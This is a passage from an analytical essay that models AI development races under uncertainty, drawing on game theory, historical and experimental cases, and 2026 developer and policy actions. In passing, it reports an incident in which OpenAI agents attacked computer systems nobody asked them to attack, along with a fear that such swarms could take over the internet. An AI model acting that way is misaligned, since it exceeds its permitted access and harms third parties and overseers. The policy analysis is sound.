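The American decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb is a clearer case of a state racing before it knew the goal was achievable. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some of them called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that used nuclear fusion, although nobody had a workable design.

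The General Advisory Committee, the scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in a report of 30 October 1949, but estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Most of the committee argued that if the Soviets built one, America's stock of atomic bombs would still deter them. In terms of the race models, they thought coming second would be much less harmful than advocates of the programme feared.

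President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon and decided to go ahead when they said yes. The Soviet atomic test had shown that the rival was closer than Americans thought. Such news intensifies racing in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues. The test lacked the encouraging effect in Choi's model, however, because it had not shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

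Disappointing results did not stop the American programme either. In 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the leading design would probably not work. Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable approach early in 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952. Fear of the Soviet Union helped sustain the work, but so did the Korean War, which began in June 1950 and brought a large increase in military spending.

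The episode fits pre-emption better than pessimistic learning, but it does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Truman's advisers thought success more likely than not, and the United States could fund the attempt and keep its atomic arsenal. If they had known that a hydrogen bomb was possible and three years away, their fear of a Soviet weapon would have given them at least as much reason to build one.

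## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the answer

In most of the models so far, the first developer to cross the threshold for runaway self-improvement wins a prize. If crossing it could also ruin everyone, including the winner, developers have a reason to hold back even when they are ahead. They are then uncertain about a danger as well as a prize. In this section, "racing" means continuing when stopping was possible, unless noted otherwise.

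### The value of waiting

Uncertainty normally favours delay when a step cannot be undone. Suppose a company can spend 50 on a project that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and that it will learn which in a year. If it invests now, it gains 10 on average. If it waits, it invests only when the value is 100, so it gains 50 half the time. That averages 25, or about 23 after discounting at 10%. If the company knew the project was worth 60, waiting would only postpone the gain of 10. The average value is 60 in both cases, so the uncertainty alone makes waiting worthwhile.

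A rival can eliminate this advantage. If a company would lose the project to a competitor by waiting, then waiting is worth nothing and the company invests at once.

Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies what happens between these extremes. Two firms can each start research aimed at the same patent, whose value moves up and down at random. Discovery takes an unpredictable time, so a firm that starts second can still win. Suppose starting costs 20, each firm's hazard rate is 0.2 a year once it starts, and the discount rate is 10%. The patent's value has no trend, so higher volatility widens the spread of future values without changing the average. A firm with no rival would break even by starting when the patent is worth 30. Weeds's equations give the values at which firms actually start:

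| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | Firm with no rival | First of two rivals, if each fears pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 31 |
| 40% | 71 | 37 |
| 70% | 126 | 50 |

Fear of pre-emption removes most of the delay, but even the firm that moves first waits longer when the future is more uncertain.

At 70% volatility, the rivals can also both wait until the patent is worth about 211, which is longer than a firm with no rival would wait. A firm that started earlier would gain only a temporary lead before the other followed, and both do better by putting off the expensive race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. At 20% or 40% volatility, a firm gains more from a head start than from waiting along with its rival, so this outcome does not hold.

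Waiting benefits the firms in these examples because they learn what the patent has become worth without spending anything. An AI developer that paused would benefit in the same way only if somebody used the time to find out how dangerous the next step was, or to make it safer.

### A disaster that spares nobody

One might expect a large enough disaster to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not if the disaster would hit both sides equally. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *s* the AI is safe and brings the first state a value *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. If the second state gets nothing from a rival's success, the two can expect

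$$\text{First}=sV-(1-s)D-I,\qquad \text{Second}=-(1-s)D$$

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether or not a state deploys first, so it cancels when the state compares the two options. Suppose *V* is 30, *I* is 10, *s* is 80% and *D* is 200. The state that deploys first expects to lose 26 and the other expects to lose 40, so going first is better by 14. If *D* rises to 2,000, the expected losses become 386 and 400, and the difference is still 14.

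Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when *D* is 200, and from 12.5 to 512.5 when *D* is 2,000. A worse disaster widens the region without making states more careful.

But the calculation compares going first only with letting the rival go first. If neither state deployed, each would get zero, which is much better than losing 26. A state would therefore deploy only because it expected its rival to, and two states that trusted each other could both hold off. Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival will continue by default. That may be realistic, but it is an assumption about the rival and does not follow from the disaster being shared.

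The cancellation also requires that waiting does not reduce the risk. Tan assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, yet compares the two states' payoffs at a single moment. Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by 18% a year and the rival would deploy a year from now. A state that waited would then face a 16.4% risk instead of 20%. If *D*, the size of the disaster, is 200, the state would expect to lose 33 by waiting and 26 by deploying now, so it would deploy. If *D* is 2,000, it would expect to lose 328 by waiting and 386 by deploying now, so it would wait, even knowing that the rival would take the whole prize. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice once *D* exceeds about 390.

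Disagreement about safety has the opposite effect. If a state believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, then with *D* at 200 going first is better by 34 instead of 14. Tan calls the extra 20 a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the states that most fear a catastrophe may be the keenest to go first. When nobody can verify whose methods are safer, both sides can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

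Tan's model includes volatility in the value of AGI, but neither boundary of the suicide region depends on it. Both boundaries come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan does not calculate the value of being able to wait, leaving that for later work. The paper therefore does not show that pre-emption outweighs the value of waiting when the future is uncertain. In Weeds's model, which does compare the two, pre-emption outweighs the value of waiting only under some conditions.

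### Does luck make room for a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states could choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest, and that uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which they would.

Racing in their model means accepting less safety in exchange for speed. Each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states *C*. If the winner paused, there is none. A pause here means developing with every precaution, so one of the states still wins even if both pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the safety of a racing state (0.85), and *σ* the amount of luck, or noise, in the contest. A state will pause beside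 a pausing rival if

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

and will pause while its rival races if

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P)-1$$

With a winner's advantage of 1, so that a safe loser gets nothing, the formulas give the catastrophe cost a state must fear before it will pause:

| The state's position | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
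| Level with a rival that pauses | 1.59 | 0.76 |
| Level with a rival that races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.3 of a rival that races | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Behind by 0.3 a rival that races | 17.8 | 4.2 |

Speed has less effect on who wins when there is more noise. A state that races against an equal that pauses wins 82% of the time when the noise is 0.1, but only 68% when it is 0.2. With more noise, a state therefore gains less by giving up safety, and a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to stop it from racing. The effect is largest for the laggard, which at a noise level of 0.1 will keep racing unless a catastrophe would be almost 18 times as bad as winning would be good.

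Extra noise has the opposite effect on the leader, giving it slightly more reason to race because the laggard has a better chance of overtaking. The negative figure means that the leader would pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the lost prize, because racing carries a 15% chance of destroying the prize and the leader would probably win without taking that risk. A leader that feared a catastrophe at all seriously would pause with or without the extra noise.

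In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the noise represents luck in which state wins, much like the luck that Emery-Xu and colleagues added to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues describe the noise as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would not change these thresholds. Suppose the chance that it is possible were only 50%, and a state gained and lost nothing from either choice if it is not. Every expected gain and loss would halve, so the comparison between racing and pausing would come out the same. Doubt would favour a pause only if racing left a state worse off even when nothing came of it, for example because of the money spent on data centres. The calculation therefore supports the claim that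 luck in the contest makes a pause easier for equals and laggards, but it doesn't show that doubt about superintelligence has the same effect.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Suppose instead that disaster strikes when AI passes some unknown level of capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms in this position. Both advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. If the leading firm crosses the danger level, both lose all future profits. If both stop in time, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

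Because the firms don't know the danger level, every further step carries some risk of disaster, called the hazard rate. Each firm weighs this rate against the proportional rise in profit it would get by going slightly further while its rival stands still. Once the hazard rate is higher, both firms stop, provided each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops then can count on its rival to follow, because the rival would gain nothing by going on alone.

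In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share. Suppose a further year of progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 60% a year while its rival stands still: 10% because better products are worth more, and 50% because it takes customers from the rival. The two firms then respond as follows to a danger level that they know, and to one that has the same average distance but a constant hazard rate:

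| Average distance to the danger | Location known | Location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years of progress | Both stop just before 5 years | Neither ever stops |
| 1 year of progress | Both stop just before 1 year | Both stop at once |

Pure uncertainty about the danger can therefore intensify racing or end it. If the average distance is five years, the hazard rate is 20% a year, well below the 60% gain, so the firms always prefer one more step and eventually cross the line. If the average is one year, the hazard rate is 100% and the firms stop, giving up even the progress they could have made safely. They switch from racing to stopping at an average distance of 20 months, where the hazard rate equals the gain.

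Both firms would be better off stopping together than racing forever. Suppose the market is worth 1 a year at the start and the discount rate is 10%. Each firm would be worth 5 if both stopped today, but only 2.5 if neither ever did. A firm that stopped alone would be worth about 1, because its rival would carry on until it had taken most of the market. A firm that already had the whole market would have no customers to win, so it would stop at any hazard rate above 10%.

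If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, the firms do stop, but late. Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium for a case with the same profits and a hazard rate that starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. Both firms stop after 2.7 years, when there is a 63% chance that disaster has already struck.

Their model assumes that the hazard rate never falls, so developers can't learn from safe years that the danger is less likely. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a danger level exists at all, and that if it does, the hazard rate is 100% a year. The average hazard rate is 50%, so with the profits above they go ahead. If a year passes safely, their belief in the danger drops to 27%, and so does the average hazard rate. Safe years can therefore make developers less afraid, so they carry on, whereas failing to find a prize can make them lose hope and slow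 down.

### Slow detection and distrust

Firms that cannot see each other stop have a harder problem. Until its rival notices, a firm that has stopped loses customers and remains exposed to a disaster that the rival may cause. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is slow enough, both firms may never stop, even where both would have stopped if they could see each other do so. In the case where the danger is one year away on average, their formulas imply that detection would have to take more than 12 years for that to happen.

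A more ordinary delay has a milder effect. Each firm wants the other to stop first and waits for confirmation before it follows, so the technology goes further than it would if the firms could fully see what each other was doing. The expected overshoot has a limit roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that would stop immediately if they knew their rival would too, but suspect that it will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When it is high, two firms that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first, but very fast detection restores early stopping.

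These firms can never restart, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, and the risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up. The firms race if the risk is low, and the leading firm waits for safety research to catch up if it is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model too, because a firm that can develop a stronger system in secret can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

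In this second model, faster safety research makes restraint easier but cannot guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, at some levels of risk both firms still race because each expects the other to.

### Experiments with a hidden danger

Economists have used laboratory games about climate change to test how people behave near a danger threshold. Members of a group decide how much of their own money to spend on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses the threshold and everyone suffers a large loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the results: groups that know where the threshold is coordinate well enough to stay safe, but when groups don't know, coordination collapses and catastrophe becomes almost certain. Even so, people cooperate more with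 an uncertain threshold than with none.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran some of the best-known of these experiments. In 2012 they found that uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly reduced cooperation, while uncertainty about where the threshold was destroyed it. In 2014 they varied the range of possible thresholds and found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the danger, and wide ranges, where they almost never did.

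A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each of ten players will lose 30 unless the group spends at least 100. If everyone else spends 10, a player who spends nothing saves 10 but loses 30, so spending is the better choice. Spending is still better if the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 40, because the average loss is still 30.

Now suppose the players know the loss but not the threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Each unit spent within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who pays 1 for it. Everyone therefore stops paying and disaster is certain, even though all the players would be better off if each spent 15, which would make the group safe. If the threshold instead lies between 90 and 110, each unit lowers the risk by five points and is worth 1.5 to the player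 who pays for it, so cooperation is possible again. The average threshold is 100 in every case, so the difference comes only from the spread. In this example, cooperation becomes possible when the range is narrower than 30 units.

AI developers face a somewhat different problem from players in the climate game, who avoid disaster by pooling their contributions. Every developer must hold back, because a single one that goes too far can cause the disaster. A developer that goes further may also win a prize, while a player who withholds money only keeps it. If developers knew where the danger began, they could easily stay short of it, since none would gain by crossing that point. If they do not know, each counts only its own losses when deciding whether to take another step, just as the players do. The experiments therefore support the idea that uncertainty about where a danger begins weakens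 restraint, but they provide little evidence about how strong the effect would be among a few companies or states that watch each other closely.

### Beliefs about how soon

A developer's willingness to hold back may also depend on how soon it expects AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model this for two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Each country either develops AI at a normal pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk.

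In the one-off version, the outcome depends on whether the gain from accelerating, *G*, is larger than the shared harm from dangerous AGI, *D*. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. *G* is then 20% of the 80-point difference, or 16. If *D* is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *D* is above 16, either mutual caution or mutual acceleration can last.

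In the version with repeated rounds, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Let *n* be the average number of rounds that pass without AGI, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be what a country earns in each of those rounds from caution and from acceleration while its rival is cautious. If both countries choose a strategy at the start and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

$$G-D<n\,(R_1-R_2)$$

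Abraham and colleagues conclude that a low chance of AGI in each round makes cooperation easier, which is true if the countries gain more from caution before AGI arrives. With *G* at 16, *D* at 10 and an extra gain of 1 per round from caution, the countries cooperate if they expect to wait more than six rounds.

The same formula can also produce the opposite effect. Suppose *D* is 30 and acceleration earns an extra 1 per round. Fear of catastrophe then keeps the countries cautious only if they expect AGI within 14 rounds. If they expect it later, the extra income outweighs the danger. Better models already bring AI companies more revenue, so this example may be closer to the present industry, if its leaders fear a catastrophe that much.

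Uncertainty about timing alone does not change a country's choice in this version, because the formula uses only the average wait. A country that is certain the wait will be six rounds makes the same choice as one that thinks one round and eleven are equally likely. A wider spread in the odds per round would lengthen the average wait, as it did with the hazard rates in the basic race, and so could change the choice.

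### How fast the final stretch goes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how quickly competing laboratories would go through the most dangerous period, from when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Racing means choosing a larger share, while the share for safety stays at 5%.

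In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut that share to 0.06%, extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The outcomes differ because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps the whole advantage of finishing earlier. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of accumulated hazard, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule.

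The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories choose a 50% share. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow laboratories racing at that speed, not whether they will do so. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less. In the main scenario, if a single laboratory adopts the common rule's share, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

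Shorter periods make the laboratories race harder if the strength of the contest stays the same:

| Length of the period at the reference pace | Share of computing power that racing laboratories choose |
|---|---|
| 9 or 12 months | 95% (the maximum) |
| 18 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 37% |
| 36 months | 33% |

Gan keeps the total danger at the reference pace fixed, so a shorter period makes each month at a given level of capability more dangerous. Slowing down still gives safety research more time, but it also exposes the laboratories to that danger for longer, so delay removes less risk overall.

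These laboratories know how long the period will be, so the table shows the effect of speed rather than of uncertainty. It does suggest that the chance of a fast period would add far more research than an equal chance of a slow one would remove. Laboratories that know the period is 24 months choose a share of 37%. If it were equally likely to be 12 or 36 months and they found out which before they began, they would choose 95% for 12 months or 33% for 36, an average of 64%. Laboratories that had to choose before they knew would need a single share for both cases, which Gan does not calculate.

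## What frontier developers have done, and which tests would separate the predictions

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI developers prepare to slow down together, and in November it postponed part of its own work. Over the same months it handed more of its research to AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared to raise large sums from investors. Every prediction about racing fits some of this conduct, but ordinary business reasons could explain some of it too.

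### Automation and money

Developers increasingly use AI in AI research. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. In one project, published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. However, people chose the problem, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

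A developer that feared a rival getting there first would automate its research, but so would a company with no rivals. The agents in that project cost about $22 an hour, so saving money is enough of a reason to use them.

Fundraising is just as hard to interpret. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Developers who think the next few months may decide the race would raise as much as they could. But at a $1.4 trillion valuation, OpenAI could raise $30 billion by selling about 2% of the company, and any company with growing sales might do that without considering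 runaway self-improvement.

Total spending on computing power would not separate the predictions either, because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Suppose a company doubles its computing power from 100 units to 200, while the share it uses for research falls from 60% to 40%. Research computing rises by only a third, from 60 units to 80, and serving customers accounts for most of the growth. Limited chip supply can also hide a stronger wish to race. If developers already buy every chip that manufacturers can make, that wish raises the price of chips but not the amount of research. The share of computing power that a developer gives to research is therefore a better measure of racing than its total spending.

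### Offers to slow down

In its June proposal, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front, and that a developer that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model reason the same way, and will stop if they can see each other stop. Anthropic's argument also shows that it took pre-emption seriously as a reason not to stop alone.

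Others saw the proposal as a business strategy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that it came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the proposal was genuine and that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, would never slow down.

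By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. These reasons fit the models of shared catastrophe. But Amodei came to see runaway self-improvement as nearer and AI as more dangerous at the same time, so his change of mind cannot show how either belief alone would have affected him.

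*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. It also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just had two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares. A leader has the most to gain from a general slowdown, since it would probably win without taking extra risks. That would explain why Amodei called for one but not why his rivals approved, although they lose nothing by praising an essay and would benefit if Anthropic slowed down by itself.

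### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and guards against models breaking into other systems.
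- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding.

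None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much computing power it may use. A signatory could comply fully while doubling its research budget, so the Accord is not evidence of a slowdown. It could help make a slowdown possible, because outside auditors who can check safety controls might later check a limit on speed. The companies also had a more immediate reason to sign, because they had just had a run of safety failures and the Accord left them to police themselves.

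On the same day, according to Basu, Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was raising private money at the time, so the delay did not reduce what it could spend on developing AI faster.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. He expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70. (If this is a natural logarithm, a model at 0.69 assigns the correct next piece of text a probability of about 50% on average.) He proposes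 that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

An agreed limit would give developers a known stopping point in place of an unknown danger level. In the climate experiments, groups coordinated far better when they knew where the threshold was. But nobody in those games gained by crossing the threshold, because doing so brought disaster, whereas a developer that secretly passed an agreed limit might gain a lead.

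The companies would also have to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per piece look lower. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but the first uses 1.2 pieces per word and the second uses 1.5. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.75 per piece, the second has 0.60. If training had to stop once log-perplexity per piece fell to 0.70, only the second model would have to stop. Measuring per character, on the same text, would remove this problem.

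OpenAI's disclosure might also be strategic. In Kocourek's model, a firm announces its progress when doing so is likely to discourage a rival. To tell whether OpenAI had this motive, an observer would need to know whether it also publishes measurements that make it look weak.

### What Anthropic gave up

The strongest evidence of restraint is that Anthropic delayed some of its work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts it at six weeks or more, from November to January, and says it affects pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

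The delay's effect on Anthropic's position depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose all developers face the same threshold and move at the same speed, and the delay stops Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic starts three months ahead, it is still six weeks ahead after the delay and remains the only developer exploring new levels. If it starts one month ahead, it ends up two weeks behind and never regains the lead. A developer that delays for six weeks must therefore have a comfortable lead, doubt that a small lead is decisive, or fear something worse than losing. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining to allow for more security, which would also protect its lead from theft.

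The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days, because its older models keep working. If a new model would speed up research by 20%, Anthropic would lose 2.3 days of progress at the new pace, or seven days if the model would double the speed.

A waiting period rules out the most extreme runaway, in which infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time, but 14 days still allows very fast growth. If each round doubles capability and takes no longer than the wait, a 14-day wait allows 26 rounds a year, which multiply capability by about 67 million. A 90-day wait allows four, which multiply it by 16. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

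Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

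Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. If investors had believed that a six-week delay could lose a decisive prize, they should have sold. But they may have thought the delay too short to matter, or expected it to reassure regulators and customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China, and so would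 probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause at once and seek a deal. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei and Lifland therefore both accept the risk that a rival will build AI first as a reason to continue, but they disagree about when it applies.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

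Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees think releasing them would be unsafe, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees want to keep future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

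A company can hold back a model without slowing down. If it keeps its best model for its own researchers, it gives up sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one, and its rivals learn less about its progress, so even a company racing as hard as it could might do this. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Companies also delay or limit releases for other reasons. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that such models led the White House to prepare to act as a gatekeeper. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators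 30 days of access before release. Around the same time, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Serving large models also takes many chips, so a chip shortage alone could delay a release.

Almost all the restraint so far has come from developers at or near the front, whereas discouragement predicts that it would come from those further behind. Meta and xAI, whose models trail the best, signed the Accord as frontier developers, so they evidently had not withdrawn by September. But signing required little of them, and a laggard moving its chips from research to customer service would have no reason to announce it. Pessimistic learning has not been properly tested, because developers have been reporting faster progress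 rather than a long period without any.

### Signs to look for

Each explanation implies a different pattern of who changes effort and when. Effort here means the computing power a developer uses to make AI more capable.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Effort peaks when rivals are close and falls as the gap widens | Close rivals work no harder than distant ones |
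| Discouragement | Laggards alone cut their effort, after falling further behind | Laggards keep up their effort as the gap grows, or the leader cuts first |
| Pessimistic learning | Everyone cuts effort after a long silence, whatever the gaps | Effort holds steady while developers' estimates of success fall |
| Rising hazard rate | Everyone speeds up as the silence continues, until no plausible location for the threshold remains | Effort falls even though developers think the next step is more likely to succeed |
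| Fear of a shared disaster | Leaders hold back, especially if they can see rivals doing the same | Developers become more worried and can watch their rivals, but still speed up |
| Customer demand or cheap capital | Research grows and shrinks with sales and the cost of raising money | Research responds to news about rivals when sales and funding have not changed |

The order of events matters because a leader may relax after a laggard gives up. In annual totals, both would appear to slow down together, as they would under pessimistic learning.

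These signs would show which mechanism is operating, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because close rivals also race hard when they know where the threshold is. A test of that effect would have to hold the average distance to the threshold fixed while uncertainty about it varies.

### How developers react to news

One feasible test would track research computing before and after news that changes beliefs about how close runaway self-improvement is. METR's November 2026 report of a doubled pace at Anthropic is an obvious candidate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters predicted earlier dates after it, and that the AI Futures Project's timelines shortened dramatically. Mowshowitz thought many of the forecasters should have updated months earlier.

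Anthropic already had the data, so the report should have affected its rivals more. Researchers could divide those rivals into developers close to Anthropic and developers far behind, and compare how each group changed the share of its computing power that went to capability research. Developers can change that share within weeks, much faster than they can build a data centre. Pre-emption predicts that the close group would raise its share by more than the distant group. Discouragement predicts that only the distant group would cut its share. If both groups raised their shares equally, that would count against both predictions and suggest general enthusiasm or growing demand. Testing pessimistic learning would require the opposite kind of news, such as a later report that the acceleration had faded. It predicts that all developers would then cut back, including those whose position in the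 race had not changed.

Such data would have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could record the research share and report it confidentially. The test would require other developers to allow the same.

A single news event would not be enough to separate the predictions. METR's report suggested both that the threshold was nearer and that Anthropic was further along than outsiders had thought, and these two findings could affect a rival differently. Other news also followed soon after. Forecasters were already responding to the report on 18 November, OpenAI published its measurements on the 22nd, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on the 30th.

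The number of developers is also small. Suppose researchers compare three close developers with three distant ones, and a developer's research share normally moves by about 5 percentage points from month to month. The groups would need to differ by about 8 points for the difference to stand out from chance. Combining ten separate news events would reduce this threshold to about 2.5 points.

METR's report also changed the average forecast, so even a clear reaction to it would not isolate the effect of uncertainty. A better test would use news that widens the range of forecasts without changing the average, such as two respected evaluators publishing conflicting estimates equally far above and below the previous one. Researchers would then need to check that developers' beliefs had changed in that way.

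### Asking for whole forecasts

Regular surveys could provide that check, but only if they asked for more than a median date. Suppose two developers each think there is an even chance of reaching the threshold within four years:

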